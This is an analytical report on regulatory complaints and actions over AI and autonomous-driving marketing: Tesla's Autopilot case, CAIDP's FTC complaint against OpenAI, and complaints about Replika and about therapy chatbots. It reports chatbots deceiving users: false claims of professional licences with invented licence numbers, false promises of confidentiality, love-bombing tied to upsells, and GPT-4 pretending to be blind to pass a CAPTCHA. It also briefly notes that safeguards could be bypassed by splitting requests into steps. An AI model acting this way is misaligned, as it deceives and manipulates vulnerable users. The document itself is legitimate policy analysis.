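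Finally, Tesla claimed that California's rules on advertising autonomous vehicles violated the First Amendment by restricting "truthful and nonmisleading" speech. American courts protect truthful advertising but not misleading advertising, so this defence depended on the central question in the case, whether the names were misleading. The judge's finding that they were greatly weakened it.

### The penalty and what Tesla changed

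The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. She reasoned that without the threat of suspension, the DMV had no grounds to expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name. A suspension would have been expensive for Tesla because California was its largest US market and its Fremont factory made every Model 3 sold in North America.

The DMV imposed much less. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so Tesla could continue production. It gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" and would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla failed to do so. The DMV mentioned no fine or compensation for customers, although it had said in 2023 that restitution was a possible remedy.

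On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla, under threat of suspension, had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla went further than the DMV required and discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops (2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the November 2023 accusations, so the accusations alone seem to have prompted that change.

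In a petition dated 13 February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The company argued that everyone who bought or used the features had seen "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. It also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640, 2026, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*).

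The criticism of the DMV's evidence has some merit, because a law professor is not an obvious authority on how car buyers understand a brand name, and a survey of buyers would have been more persuasive. But the judge did not have to find that anyone was deceived, so the lack of consumer witnesses matters less than Tesla suggested.

### How long it took, and whether the complaints mattered

The DMV's decision of 16 December 2025 was the first binding result, more than seven and a half years after the groups' first letter to the FTC. The DMV opened its investigation about three years after that letter, and about three more years passed between the first accusations and the hearing. By comparison, the FTC announced its proposed settlement over Google Buzz about thirteen months after EPIC complained.

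There is little evidence that the complaints contributed to the DMV's case. The DMV did not mention the groups in either of its announcements. If Tesla's account is right, the agency had looked at the Autopilot name before the groups wrote to it. It took no visible action for almost two years after their second letter, and news of its investigation came within two weeks of a fatal crash. The DMV also dated the advertising in its case from May 2021, so it could not simply reuse the older statements the groups had collected.

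On the other hand, the groups had told the DMV in 2018 that Tesla's marketing made Level 2 cars sound autonomous, and the DMV later made much the same argument. Gordon, the director who announced the decision, had received their 2019 letter. The letters may have helped staff frame the case, but the DMV could well have brought it without them.

### Why this claim could be proved

The DMV could show what Tesla had claimed without access to its internal records, because the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were on the company's website. Tesla also acknowledged in its own disclaimers that a driver had to supervise the car, so the main dispute was about what the names meant to a reasonable buyer. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a company has kept a promise to test an AI model.

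Tesla was advertising a product to buyers, some of whom had paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for Full Self-Driving. It could hardly argue that the name was part of a technical discussion or did not influence purchases.

The third advantage was that Tesla needed a state licence to sell cars in California. The DMV could threaten that licence over a first violation of advertising rules written for vehicles, whereas the FTC can rarely seek a fine for a first violation. Companies that offer chatbots generally need no comparable state licence. But a licensing agency still has to decide to use its power, and the DMV took years to do so.

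Tesla's customers have found similar cases harder to pursue in court. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed some California buyers to sue as a class. The judge reasoned that buyers were "highly likely to visit the website" where Tesla made its claims, because the company sells directly to the public (Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). An appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). It found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The DMV had won without having to prove that any particular buyer saw or believed Tesla's claims.

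## The 2023 complaint against OpenAI over GPT-4

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases. Marc Rotenberg signed the complaint, and parts of it resemble the one EPIC had filed against HireVue. But EPIC had objected to particular features of Buzz and of HireVue's software, whereas CAIDP objected to a whole product that people could use for almost anything. CAIDP could therefore allege many more harms, but it was harder to say which of OpenAI's statements was false.

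### Eight kinds of harm

CAIDP called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It grouped the harms under eight headings: bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. It relied mainly on the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and the safeguards it had added.

In the system card, OpenAI said that GPT-4 could reinforce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups and might lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack. It also worried that competition between AI companies would lead to "a decline in safety standards". Expert forecasters whom OpenAI consulted about that last risk predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce it. CAIDP quoted all of this and pointed out that OpenAI had released the model anyway.

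Advocacy groups usually struggle to find out what a company knows about its product's risks, but OpenAI had published what it knew. Knowing about a risk doesn't by itself violate Section 5, though, and if regulators punished companies for frank risk assessments, companies would probably write vaguer ones. CAIDP argued that a company cannot escape responsibility for dangers by listing them. It objected to OpenAI's usage policy, which told customers to put disclaimers on medical, financial and legal products. It also quoted a recent FTC warning that telling customers about misuse is "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors".

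CAIDP's other evidence was uneven. The strongest was a March 2023 bug that had shown some users' chat histories to other users. CAIDP also cited the security company Check Point, which had found criminals using ChatGPT to write malicious software.

The section on children was weaker. It relied largely on a senator's letter about My AI, a chatbot that had told researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents. My AI used OpenAI's technology but was Snapchat's product. Under "consumer protection", CAIDP mostly repeated questions from BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer groups, such as what would happen if banks used ChatGPT to advise people on debt. The FTC would have needed more than a list of questions, although Section 5 covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so CAIDP did not have to show that anyone had already been harmed.

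### Guidance and principles

O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4 Amid Growing Pressure* (2023) summarised the complaint as alleging violations of Section 5, the FTC's AI guidance, and emerging norms for governing AI. Of these, only Section 5 was binding on OpenAI.

The guidance consisted largely of advice to businesses on the FTC's website. In 2020, for example, the head of the consumer protection bureau wrote that the use of AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound". CAIDP treated these words as requirements and said GPT-4 met none of them. Its objection about transparency had some basis, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, training data or training methods. But such advice explains how the FTC may apply the law and cannot create a new duty to publish training data.

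CAIDP could have relied more on the passages in the FTC's guidance that restated existing law. In 2021 the FTC told companies that their claims about AI must be "truthful, non-deceptive, and backed up by evidence". To use that advice against OpenAI, CAIDP needed to identify a claim OpenAI had made but could not back up.

CAIDP also reused EPIC's argument from the HireVue case that the OECD's AI principles were "established public policies". It made the same claim about the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 set of principles supported by more than 300 experts and 70 organisations. The US government had endorsed the OECD principles, but CAIDP cited no such endorsement of the Universal Guidelines, so its claim about them was hard to justify.

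CAIDP acknowledged in a footnote that the FTC Act limits this argument, because public policy "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP still had to meet the FTC's test for unfair injury. Its complaint stated that test twice but never applied it to GPT-4 step by step.

### Which statement misled whom?

The deception argument begins in paragraph 71, where CAIDP wrote that people often call GPT-4's false outputs "hallucinations" or "fabrications", but that the FTC should understand them as "deception". CAIDP took this usage from a paper by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who suggested the word for cases where a language model causes a user to believe something false.

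The FTC's definition is different because it concerns what a company leads consumers to believe. If ChatGPT invents a court case, the user may come to believe something false about the law, but OpenAI has not necessarily misled the user about ChatGPT. Similarly, the publisher of an encyclopedia that contains mistakes deceives buyers only if it gives them a false impression of how reliable the encyclopedia is.

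CAIDP could have argued that everything ChatGPT writes is a statement by OpenAI. This would have been ambitious because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so any error that mattered to a user could be a violation. A more promising argument was that ChatGPT's confident manner implies a reliability it lacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 supported this argument. In it, OpenAI warned that the model's errors could be more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of its "authoritative tone", and that users might come to trust the model after it answered correctly on subjects they knew. CAIDP quoted both warnings but didn't use them to make a claim about what OpenAI had led its customers to believe.

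OpenAI would have answered that it had told people about the problem. Seven of the complaint's 18 paragraphs on deception quote OpenAI's own warnings, including one from the web page that introduced ChatGPT, which said the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". CAIDP could have replied that few customers read such pages and that a warning elsewhere does not always correct a misleading impression. California's case against Tesla later succeeded on similar reasoning. But CAIDP used the warnings to show that OpenAI knew about the errors. It did not argue that customers were unlikely to see the warnings, and it offered no survey of what ChatGPT users believed.

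Some of CAIDP's examples involved people deceived by GPT-4 or its users, rather than consumers misled by OpenAI. GPT-4 had pretended to be blind to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, but this did not mislead the person about whether to buy or use an OpenAI product. CAIDP also quoted OpenAI's concern that people might use GPT-4 to produce content "intended to mislead", in which case the user would be deceiving others. The FTC can sometimes pursue a company for supplying the means of someone else's deception, but CAIDP did not invoke this theory, which ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* discusses in connection with data breaches.

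In paragraph 78, CAIDP came closest to identifying a misleading statement by OpenAI. It cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had criticised the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4. They said OpenAI might have tested the model on questions in its training data, which would have inflated the scores. This fits Section 5 well because test scores are objective claims, so OpenAI needed a reasonable basis for them, and a customer choosing between models might well rely on them. But CAIDP gave the point a single paragraph and did not identify an exam on which the score was wrong. The claim was also about GPT-4's capability rather than its safety.

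CAIDP did quote some of OpenAI's statements about safety. For example, OpenAI's charter lists "long-term safety" among its principles, and the GPT-4 technical report calls the model a step towards "safely deployed AI systems". CAIDP did not allege that either statement was false, and the FTC would probably have found both too vague to test. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT could "reject inappropriate requests" was more specific. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had reported that users could easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards against malicious code by splitting a request into steps. But OpenAI had qualified this claim too, by saying that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

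OpenAI's admissions would have been more useful in an unfairness claim. Users can't easily avoid errors that sound right, even if they know in general that the model makes mistakes. CAIDP would also have had to show that the errors did substantial harm and that GPT-4's benefits did not outweigh it.

### The request to stop GPT

CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT, require independent assessments before and after future releases, and set up a public system for reporting incidents. It also wanted rules for the whole generative AI industry.

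The 20 years of audits that the FTC imposed on Google were a precedent for the assessments, although they came from a settlement after formal charges. A halt would have been much harder. The FTC would have needed a court injunction or a successful case of its own to impose one, while writing rules would have taken years.

The request for a halt was part of a wider campaign. The day before CAIDP filed, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Rotenberg signed it. CAIDP described the letter as a call to suspend deployment, which it said was "precisely the focus" of its complaint. But the letter was about training future models, while the complaint was about selling an existing one, which the FTC has much clearer authority to regulate.

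In paragraph 116, CAIDP conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority". It still cited warnings from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that humans could lose control of AI. The concession was sensible because Section 5 protects people as consumers, and a possible future catastrophe would be very hard to present as an injury from buying a chatbot subscription.

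The FTC could still act against a false claim about catastrophic risk, because it would only have to judge the claim, not the likelihood of a catastrophe. In March 2023, CAIDP had few claims about catastrophic risk to challenge because OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework.

### From silence to a leaked demand

The FTC still had not acknowledged CAIDP's complaint when Christabel Randolph questioned the commissioners on 18 May. On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement arguing that other governments were moving faster, according to its *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023). Agencies in nine countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan, had begun investigations or legal proceedings against OpenAI. Rotenberg complained that the FTC had "yet to acknowledge the first complaint".

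Three days later, The Washington Post published a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported that the FTC had sent the 20-page document that week. Rotenberg was criticising the FTC's silence at almost the same time as it sent the demand. Without the leak, CAIDP might have continued to believe that the FTC was not acting.

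Such leaks are very rare, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the investigation on social media and complained that the leak "does not help build trust".

CAIDP filed a second, 37-page supplement on 14 November. It described enforcement by agencies abroad and new problems with ChatGPT, and accused OpenAI of failing to uphold its commitments. This accusation was potentially closer to an ordinary Section 5 case than most of the original complaint, because it concerned a gap between OpenAI's promises and its conduct. CAIDP's announcement did not specify the commitments. They may have been the voluntary pledges that OpenAI and other AI companies had made at the White House in July, which included testing models before release.

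### What the FTC asked OpenAI

The FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). It wanted to know whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", and whether it had used unfair or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". The reputational concern was that ChatGPT could make false and damaging statements about real people.

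Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, was struck by how much the FTC wanted to know about marketing. The agency requested:

- advertisements and public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products
- what OpenAI had told people about the products' limitations and risks
- research into how well consumers understood the products
- descriptions of how OpenAI marketed them to business customers

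With this material, the FTC could have tried to answer the question CAIDP's complaint left open. The advertisements would show what OpenAI had claimed, the disclosures would show how it had qualified those claims, and the research might show what customers believed.

The FTC also asked how OpenAI assessed risk and safety before releasing a new model, and what complaints it had received about the "safety challenges" listed in the GPT-4 system card. ArentFox Schiff thought the answers could support a case if they contradicted OpenAI's public statements. But the firm cautioned that many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and that OpenAI might satisfy the agency's concerns.

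### Did the complaint lead to the investigation?

CAIDP announced the investigation under the headline "Following CAIDP Complaint, FTC Launches Investigation of Open AI". It said the FTC's demand "closely traces the main issues and concerns" in the group's complaint and first supplement. The demand does overlap with the original complaint, but only in part.

| Subject | CAIDP's complaint, March 2023 | The FTC's demand, July 2023 |
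|---|---|---|
| False statements about real people | Not discussed | One of the main subjects |
| The chat-history bug | An example of a privacy failure | Questions about the incident and OpenAI's response |
| Risks in the GPT-4 system card | The main source of evidence | A request for complaints about those risks |
| Training data | Criticism of OpenAI for keeping it secret | Questions about its sources, contents and vetting |
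| Marketing | Little apart from the exam results | Requests for advertisements, risk disclosures and consumer research |
| Children's safety | A separate heading | Not mentioned in the law firms' summaries |

Much of the overlap is easy to explain without CAIDP. Anyone investigating GPT-4 in 2023 would have read the system card, and the chat-history bug was public knowledge. CAIDP had also raised so many subjects that almost any inquiry into ChatGPT would have matched some of them. The complaint did not discuss false statements about individuals, which was the FTC's most distinctive concern. CIO Dive reported that the agency also asked about training data going back to mid-2020, so its interest was not limited to GPT-4.

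The July supplement almost certainly did not prompt the demand, because FTC staff are very unlikely to have drafted and approved 49 multipart questions within three days. The March complaint came early enough to have had an influence, but the FTC was already interested in AI. It had warned companies about exaggerated AI claims in February and about deceptive uses of chatbots on 20 March, and CAIDP quoted both warnings in its complaint. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* noted that several class actions against OpenAI over privacy and intellectual property had also preceded news of the investigation.

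The FTC does not appear to have said what prompted the investigation. The agency investigated the company CAIDP had named, on some of the grounds CAIDP had raised. The complaint may have helped staff decide to open the case or choose their questions, but neither the timing nor the overlap in subjects proves that it did.

### Senator Cruz's objection

The leak also exposed the FTC's demand to criticism. Hours before the news broke, Republicans at a House hearing had accused the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, of being too aggressive towards technology companies (Hamilton, 2023). On 11 September, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Khan that the demand relied on legal theories beyond the agency's powers.

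In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, Cruz argued that Congress had never explicitly authorised the FTC to police AI. Cruz wrote that the agency had traditionally acted on harm from the use of a product, and that going after the design of an AI model would be like regulating how phones are built to stop unwanted sales calls. Cruz also argued that the FTC's questions threatened free speech. Questions about training data and disinformation would lead the FTC to judge constitutionally protected speech, and questions about people who had bypassed ChatGPT's filters would make OpenAI "snitch on users".

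The free speech objection has some merit. If the FTC had treated a model as unlawful because its training data contained "misinformation", it would have had to decide which opinions and disputed facts counted. But the objection hardly applies to the questions about marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The claim about product design is also doubtful, since part of the FTC's case over Google Buzz concerned how the service enrolled users and shared their contacts.

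Cruz also confused two legal standards. He correctly wrote that the FTC needs reason to believe a recipient has relevant evidence before it issues a demand. But he then asked Khan to show that the FTC already had reason to believe OpenAI had violated Section 5. That is the test for bringing a case, and the FTC issues demands to find out whether it can meet it.

Cruz asked for answers by 25 September, but the FTC does not appear to have published a reply. According to Mintz's August summary, the agency's general position was that Section 5 and other existing laws already applied to AI developers. Khan had also told the House hearing in July that more regulation was necessary because technology companies had grown. Because Section 5 makes no exception for new technologies, the FTC's position is a good answer to the claim that it needed special permission from Congress, but it does not settle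 how far the agency could go in judging training data.

### No announced outcome

More than three years after the demand, the FTC does not appear to have announced charges or a settlement, or said that it has closed the investigation. The last clear public information about the investigation is from 2023.

In October 2024, fifteen months after the FTC sent its demand to OpenAI, EPIC filed its own complaint against the company and asked the agency to investigate. EPIC (2024) said that OpenAI claimed to advance "safe and beneficial" AI but had failed to show that its products met even basic standards for responsible development.

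In March 2025 a member of the public requested the FTC's records on OpenAI under the Freedom of Information Act. The correspondence in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI (Federal Trade Commission)* (Wayne, 2025) includes an acknowledgement from the agency but does not show the investigation's status. The wording of the request may have reduced its chances of success, because it described an investigation into "anticompetitive practices" when the 2023 demand was about consumer protection.

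The FTC may have closed the case privately or let it lapse. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI again in 2026, along with Anthropic, this time over safety incidents (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)), but the new subpoenas do not show what happened to the earlier investigation.

### BEUC and the Italian authorities

After CAIDP filed its complaint, BEUC called on European and national authorities, including data protection agencies, to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and BEUC feared that consumers would go unprotected for years until it took effect. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said public authorities needed to "reassert control" over these systems. CAIDP had already quoted BEUC's warnings at length in its complaint.

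On 31 March 2023, one day after CAIDP filed its complaint, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The timing makes it very unlikely that CAIDP or BEUC prompted the order. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

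CAIDP had made a similar point about the legal basis in its complaint, with eight paragraphs on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The argument was of little use at the FTC, which does not enforce European law, but Italy's Garante could use it to stop the processing immediately, before finishing its investigation.

OpenAI restored the service in late April 2023 after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a step for users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the April 2023 changes, which took about four weeks, are a better measure of what Italy obtained.

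The Garante got less cooperation from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law.

In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, took up the problem CAIDP had raised in paragraph 71, opening an investigation into whether DeepSeek had adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. The AGCM treated the lack of an adequate warning as the possible offence, rather than the false outputs, so it did not have to argue that a chatbot's mistakes are statements by the company that sells it. DeepSeek agreed to make its warnings clearer and easier to find, and the AGCM closed the case around the start of 2026 by making those commitments binding.

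## Complaints about companion and therapy chatbots

In 2025, advocacy groups filed two complaints about specific statements, whereas CAIDP's complaint against OpenAI never made clear which of the company's statements had misled its customers. In January, three groups challenged advertisements for Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and romantic partners. In June, a coalition challenged chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed therapists and promised users that their conversations would be confidential.

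The FTC does not appear to have taken public action on either complaint, though it began a general study of companion chatbots that September. State authorities acted against Character.AI, but they attributed several of their investigations to a lawsuit over a teenager's death, not to the coalition's complaint.

### Replika's advertisements

The Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, filed their complaint against Replika's owner, Luka, on 28 January 2025. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, they objected to claims that:

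- Replika provides therapeutic and emotional benefits, which the groups said nobody had clinically validated
- it can resolve struggles such as loneliness and relationship difficulties
- it can teach languages and coach users about money, which they called unsubstantiated
- scientific research supports it, although the advertisements often misstated the studies
- satisfied users recommend it, although those users did not exist and some testimonials displayed real people's social media handles

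These allegations were much better suited to the FTC than most of CAIDP's. The claims appeared in Luka's own advertisements, so Luka was clearly responsible for them. Under the reasonable basis requirement, the groups had to prove only that Luka lacked adequate evidence that Replika relieves loneliness, not that Replika fails to relieve it.

Luka could have pointed to some favourable research. Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that studies had found companion apps could support people. But the studies also found that some users became "deeply connected or addicted" and that the apps could increase social anxiety offline. This mixed evidence might support a cautious claim that some users feel less lonely, but it hardly supports a promise of therapy.

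The allegation about testimonials was probably the easiest to check, because the FTC could have asked Luka who the people in them were. It could also have been the most expensive for Luka, because a company that knowingly breaks the FTC's rule against fake reviews and testimonials can face a penalty for a first violation. The rule took effect in October 2024 and would not cover advertisements that had stopped running by then.

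The groups also said that several of the advertisements were aimed at teenagers, although Replika is officially for adults. If the advertisements were aimed at teenagers, the FTC would consider how a teenager was likely to understand them.

### Replika's design

The groups also called the app itself deceptive. They said Luka made its chatbots seem as human as possible, which led users to form unhealthy attachments to a commercial product. The chatbots have elaborate life stories and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. According to Chow, the groups also alleged that:

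- a chatbot would send a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who clicked on it would see an offer to buy the premium version
- chatbots promoted the premium version at especially emotional or sexually charged moments

Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, accused the chatbots of "love-bombing" new users with intimate messages. A 2023 study partly supports this accusation, finding that Replika's chatbots tried to speed up relationships, for example by giving presents, and that users could become attached within two weeks.

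This part of the complaint was harder to fit under deception law. Someone who knows that Replika is software has not necessarily been misled when it claims to have feelings, even if the claim affects them. The groups also relied on Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which was probably the better argument, since users may find it hard to avoid an attachment that builds gradually. But the FTC would then have had to weigh the harm against the comfort the app gives other users.

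In the blog post *Replika Controversy 2026*, Alex (2026), a Replika user, compared the blurred images to the locked features common in other free apps, but was more troubled by offers that appear while a user is confiding in the chatbot.

The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seemed unlikely to pursue this kind of claim. In a 2024 statement about targeted advertising, he wrote that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He could hold that view and still act on fake testimonials or false health claims, because those cases involve no judgement about what users ought to feel.

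In April 2025, a study of user reviews, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), found that numerous reviewers blamed Luka for unwanted sexual behaviour by its chatbots. The study also noted that Luka's own advertisements promoted flirting and "provocative selfies". Reviews cannot show how common the problem was, because people with a grievance are more likely to write one.

Luka did not respond to Time magazine's requests for comment on the complaint. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered earlier criticism by telling The Washington Post that "you just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat". That is a fair point about chatbot conversations, but not about advertisements, which a company can check before publishing them.

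Alex found no formal FTC action on the complaint by March 2026, and there appears to have been none since. Italy's Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, mainly because it lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages properly. The complaint probably did not prompt the fine, since the Garante had already restricted Replika in 2023.

### What the therapy chatbots said

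The Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer organisations, led the complaint about therapy chatbots, which it filed on 12 June 2025 with 21 other groups, including EPIC and the Tech Justice Law Project.

Both platforms let users create a "character" by entering details such as a name, a description and a greeting. The company's language model then writes the character's replies. In the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), the coalition reported that searches for "licensed therapist" turned up numerous characters that claimed to be mental health providers. One on Character.AI, with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), had recorded 46 million interactions.

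The coalition tested a popular therapy character on each platform, and one that it had made itself:

- Meta's "therapyy" gave licence details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" to verify them, which led to a page that did not exist.
- Character.AI's "Therapist" claimed to be a licensed counsellor but would not give its licence number, falsely stating that professional ethics forbade it.
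- The coalition created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed a North Carolina licence, with the number 5255. The state's social work board had nobody listed under that number.

404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* wrongly placed the test of the unlicensed character on Meta's platform.

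That test was a single conversation, and the tester asked a leading question, saying they were glad to see that the chatbot was a licensed therapist. Language models often go along with what a user assumes, so a neutral question might have produced a more honest answer. But real users who had seen the word "licensed" in a character's tagline could easily have asked in the same way.

Other people got false answers without such prompting. When a 404 Media journalist asked a Meta character whether it was a licensed therapist, it said yes, listed its qualifications and supplied a licence number. Four US senators wrote to Meta in June 2025 that their staff had independently reproduced many of the journalist's results.

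### Whether the companies made these claims

The therapy chatbots' false statements described the service itself, unlike ChatGPT's mistakes about the world. A user who asks whether a therapist is licensed or whether the conversation is private is deciding whether to use the service and what to reveal. The FTC would probably treat the same false answers from a clinic's receptionist as the clinic's claims.

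Character.AI and Meta could reply that users created the characters. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. The coalition argued that the law does not apply here because the companies' models write the replies. The unlicensed character is good evidence for this, since the model's replies contradicted what the user who created the character had written.

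The argument is weaker for taglines and opening greetings, which creators can write themselves. The claim that Character.AI's "Therapist" held licences first appeared in its greeting, so a user may have written it, although the chatbot repeated it when the coalition asked.

The coalition also accused both companies of deception for allowing characters that broke the companies' terms of service. Meta's terms forbid using its AIs to seek professional advice, and Character.AI's forbid content that offers medical advice. But these are rules for users, and the coalition did not quote either company promising to remove every character that broke them. The coalition more persuasively pointed out that Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, and could have blocked licensed professionals too.

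### The disclaimers

Character.AI has mainly argued in its defence that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. Its "Therapist" character carried the warning "This is not a real person or licensed professional", along with a statement that nothing said in the chat was a substitute for professional advice. Meta has similarly said that it labels its characters as AI.

Character.AI's warning was a better defence to the allegation about licences than Tesla's disclaimers were in its case, because the warning appeared in the chat and contradicted the false claim. A reasonable user might also have expected fiction on a site full of invented characters, and taken "licensed therapist" as part of a role.

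But the FTC judges the overall impression, not whether accurate words appeared somewhere. According to the coalition, the warning was in smaller type than "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" and disappeared as the conversation continued. It was also missing from the emails that Character.AI sent to bring users back, the last of them 18 days after the testers stopped chatting. A user who asked about a licence later in the conversation would have received a specific false answer with no warning on the screen, and a teenager or someone in distress might well have believed it.

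Meta's warning was weaker. It said that AI generates the messages and that some "may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but it did not mention licences and disappeared after the first few messages.

The coalition did not survey users to find out how many thought they were talking to a qualified therapist, so a regulator would have had to infer this from the transcripts.

The disclaimers were a much weaker defense against the allegation about confidentiality. Character.AI's "Therapist" told the coalition that "anything you share with me is confidential" unless a legal process required disclosure. Meta's "therapyy" claimed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected its conversations. Yet Character.AI's policies allowed the company to use people's messages for training its models and for marketing, and the coalition said Meta's policies were similarly broad.

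A user could believe the warnings and still think the chats were private, because knowing that a therapist is software doesn't show who can read the conversation. The companies could point to their privacy policies, but the FTC would be unlikely to expect a user who had just received a direct answer to check it against a long legal document. This was probably the strongest allegation in the complaint, and it was easy to prove because a regulator needed only the transcript and the published policy.

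### Why the groups filed in so many places

The coalition sent its complaint to more than 100 offices: the FTC and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and Washington DC. According to the complaint, these bodies may have different powers. Filing widely also made the coalition less dependent on a response from the FTC, and it took little extra work because every office received the same document.

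The licensing boards were the most unusual choice. They enforce laws against practising without a licence, so they may be able to act against a false claim of professional status without proving that it influenced a consumer's decision. The chatbots had also claimed licences from particular states, which gave those states' authorities an obvious interest. The consumer groups in the Tesla case had gone to California's DMV for similar reasons.

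Legislators wrote most licensing laws with human practitioners in mind. A company could argue that software cannot practise medicine, or that the user who created the character was responsible. When a complaint goes to many offices, each may also assume that another will take the case.

### The FTC's study

On 11 September 2025, the FTC opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send one to Luka, which makes Replika, even though it had received a complaint about Replika less than eight months earlier.

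The FTC focused on children and teenagers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), it asked how the companies:

- made money from users' engagement
- developed and approved characters
- tested for harm before and after release
- used disclosures, advertising and other representations to users

The questions about characters and disclosures could produce evidence relevant to the therapy chatbots, but the study did not investigate the coalition's allegations.

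The FTC does not appear to have credited either complaint. Ferguson said the study would help the agency understand how companies developed their products and protected children. Two other commissioners, Mark Meador and Melissa Holyoak, issued their own statements. One of them cited reports of "alarming interactions with young users" and of employees who had warned their companies about the chatbots, according to The Washington Times (2025).

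The FTC had also heard about therapy chatbots before the coalition wrote to it. Futurism reported that the American Psychological Association sent the agency a letter in December 2024, prompted by two lawsuits against Character.AI. The plaintiffs in one suit had objected to characters styled as therapists. FTC staff had also given companies informal advice about therapy bots. The blog post *Succor borne every minute* quotes Michael Atleson, of the agency's advertising division, telling them that "your therapy bots aren't licensed psychologists".

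DLA Piper (2025) warned that 6(b) studies often take years to produce a report. By early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published one or announced any charges arising from the study.

### State actions against Character.AI and Meta

Texas came closest to acting on the coalition's complaint. In August 2025, two months after the filing, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as mental health professionals. Paxton also objected that the chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms let the companies use the conversations. The complaint had named the same two companies and made much the same allegations, so it may well have contributed to the investigation. But Paxton does not appear to have credited it, and 404 Media's reporting and the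 senators' letter had already made similar allegations public.

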